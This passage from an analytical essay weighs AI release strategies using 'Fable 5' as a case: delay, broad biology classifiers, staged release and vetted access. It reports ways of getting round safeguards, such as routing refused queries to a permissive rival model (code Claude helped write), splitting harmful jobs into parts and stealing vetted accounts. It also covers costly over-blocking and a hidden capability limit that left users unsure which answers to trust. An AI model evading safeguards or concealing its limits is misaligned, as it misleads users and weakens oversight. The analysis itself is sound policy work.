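The same case illustrates the argument that one lab's delay mostly hurts its own customers if attackers can use a rival's model instead. When Claude would refuse a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Biasini describes another attacker who switched to an uncensored model to finish a task after the first model refused, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*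 (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation.

Supporters of waiting can answer that a substitute is often worse. In another case from Anthropic, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger Claude models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The project continued, but Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic doesn't claim that this researcher, or the virologists on the platform, intended harm.

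The argument from substitutes is therefore strongest for models that are no better than what attackers can already get, and weakest for the most capable model in the world. But if every lab points to a rival with weaker safeguards, no lab has a reason to wait. A common minimum such as FAR.AI's would help, because a delay achieves more when attackers have no easy alternative.

Defenders also lose when a model stays private. OpenAI describes them as "often outnumbered and under-resourced". After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic defended continuing to release models that people could misuse in this way. It said that the abilities that made Claude useful to the hackers also made it crucial for defence, and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. But those investigators work at Anthropic, so they would have had Claude even without a public release. Anthropic's argument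 supports giving defenders the model, but it supports a public release only to the extent that a lab can't identify the defenders in advance.

### What does over-blocking cost?

At launch, Fable 5 handed requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some users were affected far more than others. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, so a biologist could be unable to use the new model for most of the working day, while a novelist might notice no difference.

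The blocking affected patients and students as well as scientists. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on August 7, two months after launch, it said users would see far fewer interruptions when asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. In its tests, the change cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

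The line between harmless and dangerous requests is hard to draw more precisely because medicine and weapons research overlap. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure collapse. A classifier given only a request to isolate the toxic part of a venom can't distinguish a user who wants to make a medicine from one who wants to make a poison.

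Within three days of the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards. Security workers had good reason to complain, because the classifiers block penetration testing, exploit writing and bug bounty hunting, which are all routine in their profession.

AI researchers objected more to the hidden limit on Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. The limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But the damage went well beyond that traffic, because users who know that the model sometimes hides its limits can't be sure which answers to trust. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would hurt people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised when it made the limit visible, but warned that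 the change might cause more false positives.

Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in an otherwise enthusiastic post. Blocking too much can also reduce safety if it drives honest users to products with weaker safeguards or gives them a reason to learn jailbreaks.

Even so, Anthropic's decision looks reasonable compared with a longer delay. The company says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have held the model back from everyone by weeks or months. As an example of what users would have missed in that time, Anthropic said at launch that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose this example to sell the model, so it isn't typical. But the broad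 block still gave most users the full model and the rest an answer from a weaker one, whereas a delay would have made everyone wait.

The arrangement is fair only if the lab then narrows the block. A company has less reason to hurry once most of its customers are happy, because the people still waiting may be too few to affect its sales. Anthropic did keep working on the problem and achieved an 85% reduction, but professional biologists were still waiting after two months.

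### Can a lab do something in between?

A lab can give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone else later. In the worked example, suppose that defenders account for $20 million of the $60 million that users gain each week. If they get the model immediately and everyone else waits four weeks, the delay costs $160 million instead of $240 million. That is less than the $200 million of damage the delay averts in the third row, so delaying the wider release becomes the better choice, even though the lab could have fixed its safeguards after release. This assumes that no early user leaks or misuses the model.

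Staged release works best when a fairly small number of organisations can protect everyone else. That was true of Project Glasswing, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation reaches a vast number of computers. Staged release does much less for town councils and small clinics that run their own badly configured systems, and they are unlikely to be among the first partners. Foreign organisations are also at a disadvantage, as the slow return of Mythos 5 to Glasswing's international partners showed.

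Vetted access lets a lab keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people whose identity and work it has checked. Guru and colleagues describe such a programme for security workers, and Anthropic has since introduced one for life scientists. Some form of vetting seems unavoidable in biology. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, which could lead to either medicines or weapons, and the classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. The company concluded that a classifier alone can't allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones, because both can involve the same request.

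Checking credentials doesn't fully solve this. The bird flu researcher appeared to work at a credible institution, and scientists in a state weapons programme may have excellent qualifications and not know what their work is for. A lab may therefore exclude whole institutions or countries, which shuts out a lot of harmless science. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work.

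Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. But the hacktivist who attacked European political parties used access stolen from other customers to run Claude for a month. A lab that relaxes its safeguards for some accounts has to watch them closely, so the researchers and security firms it trusts most may have to give up some privacy.

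The narrowest option is to block only the most dangerous functions. Anthropic tries to judge whether a function helps attackers much more than defenders. Ransomware clearly does, so blocking it barely affects honest users. Writing exploits is harder to classify, because security testers need to do it too. Attackers can also split a dangerous job into harmless-looking parts, as the hackers did in 2025, so labs that block by function also need to monitor everything an account does over days or weeks.

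For a model as capable as Fable 5, it is better to combine early access for defenders, a public release with broad blocks, and vetted access for specialists than to rely on any one of them. This approach is worst for people who do specialist work without an institution behind them, such as students, self-taught bug hunters and volunteers who maintain free software. An application process is fairer to them than a list of invited partners, but a hospital or a security firm will probably still find it much easier to prove that it can be trusted.
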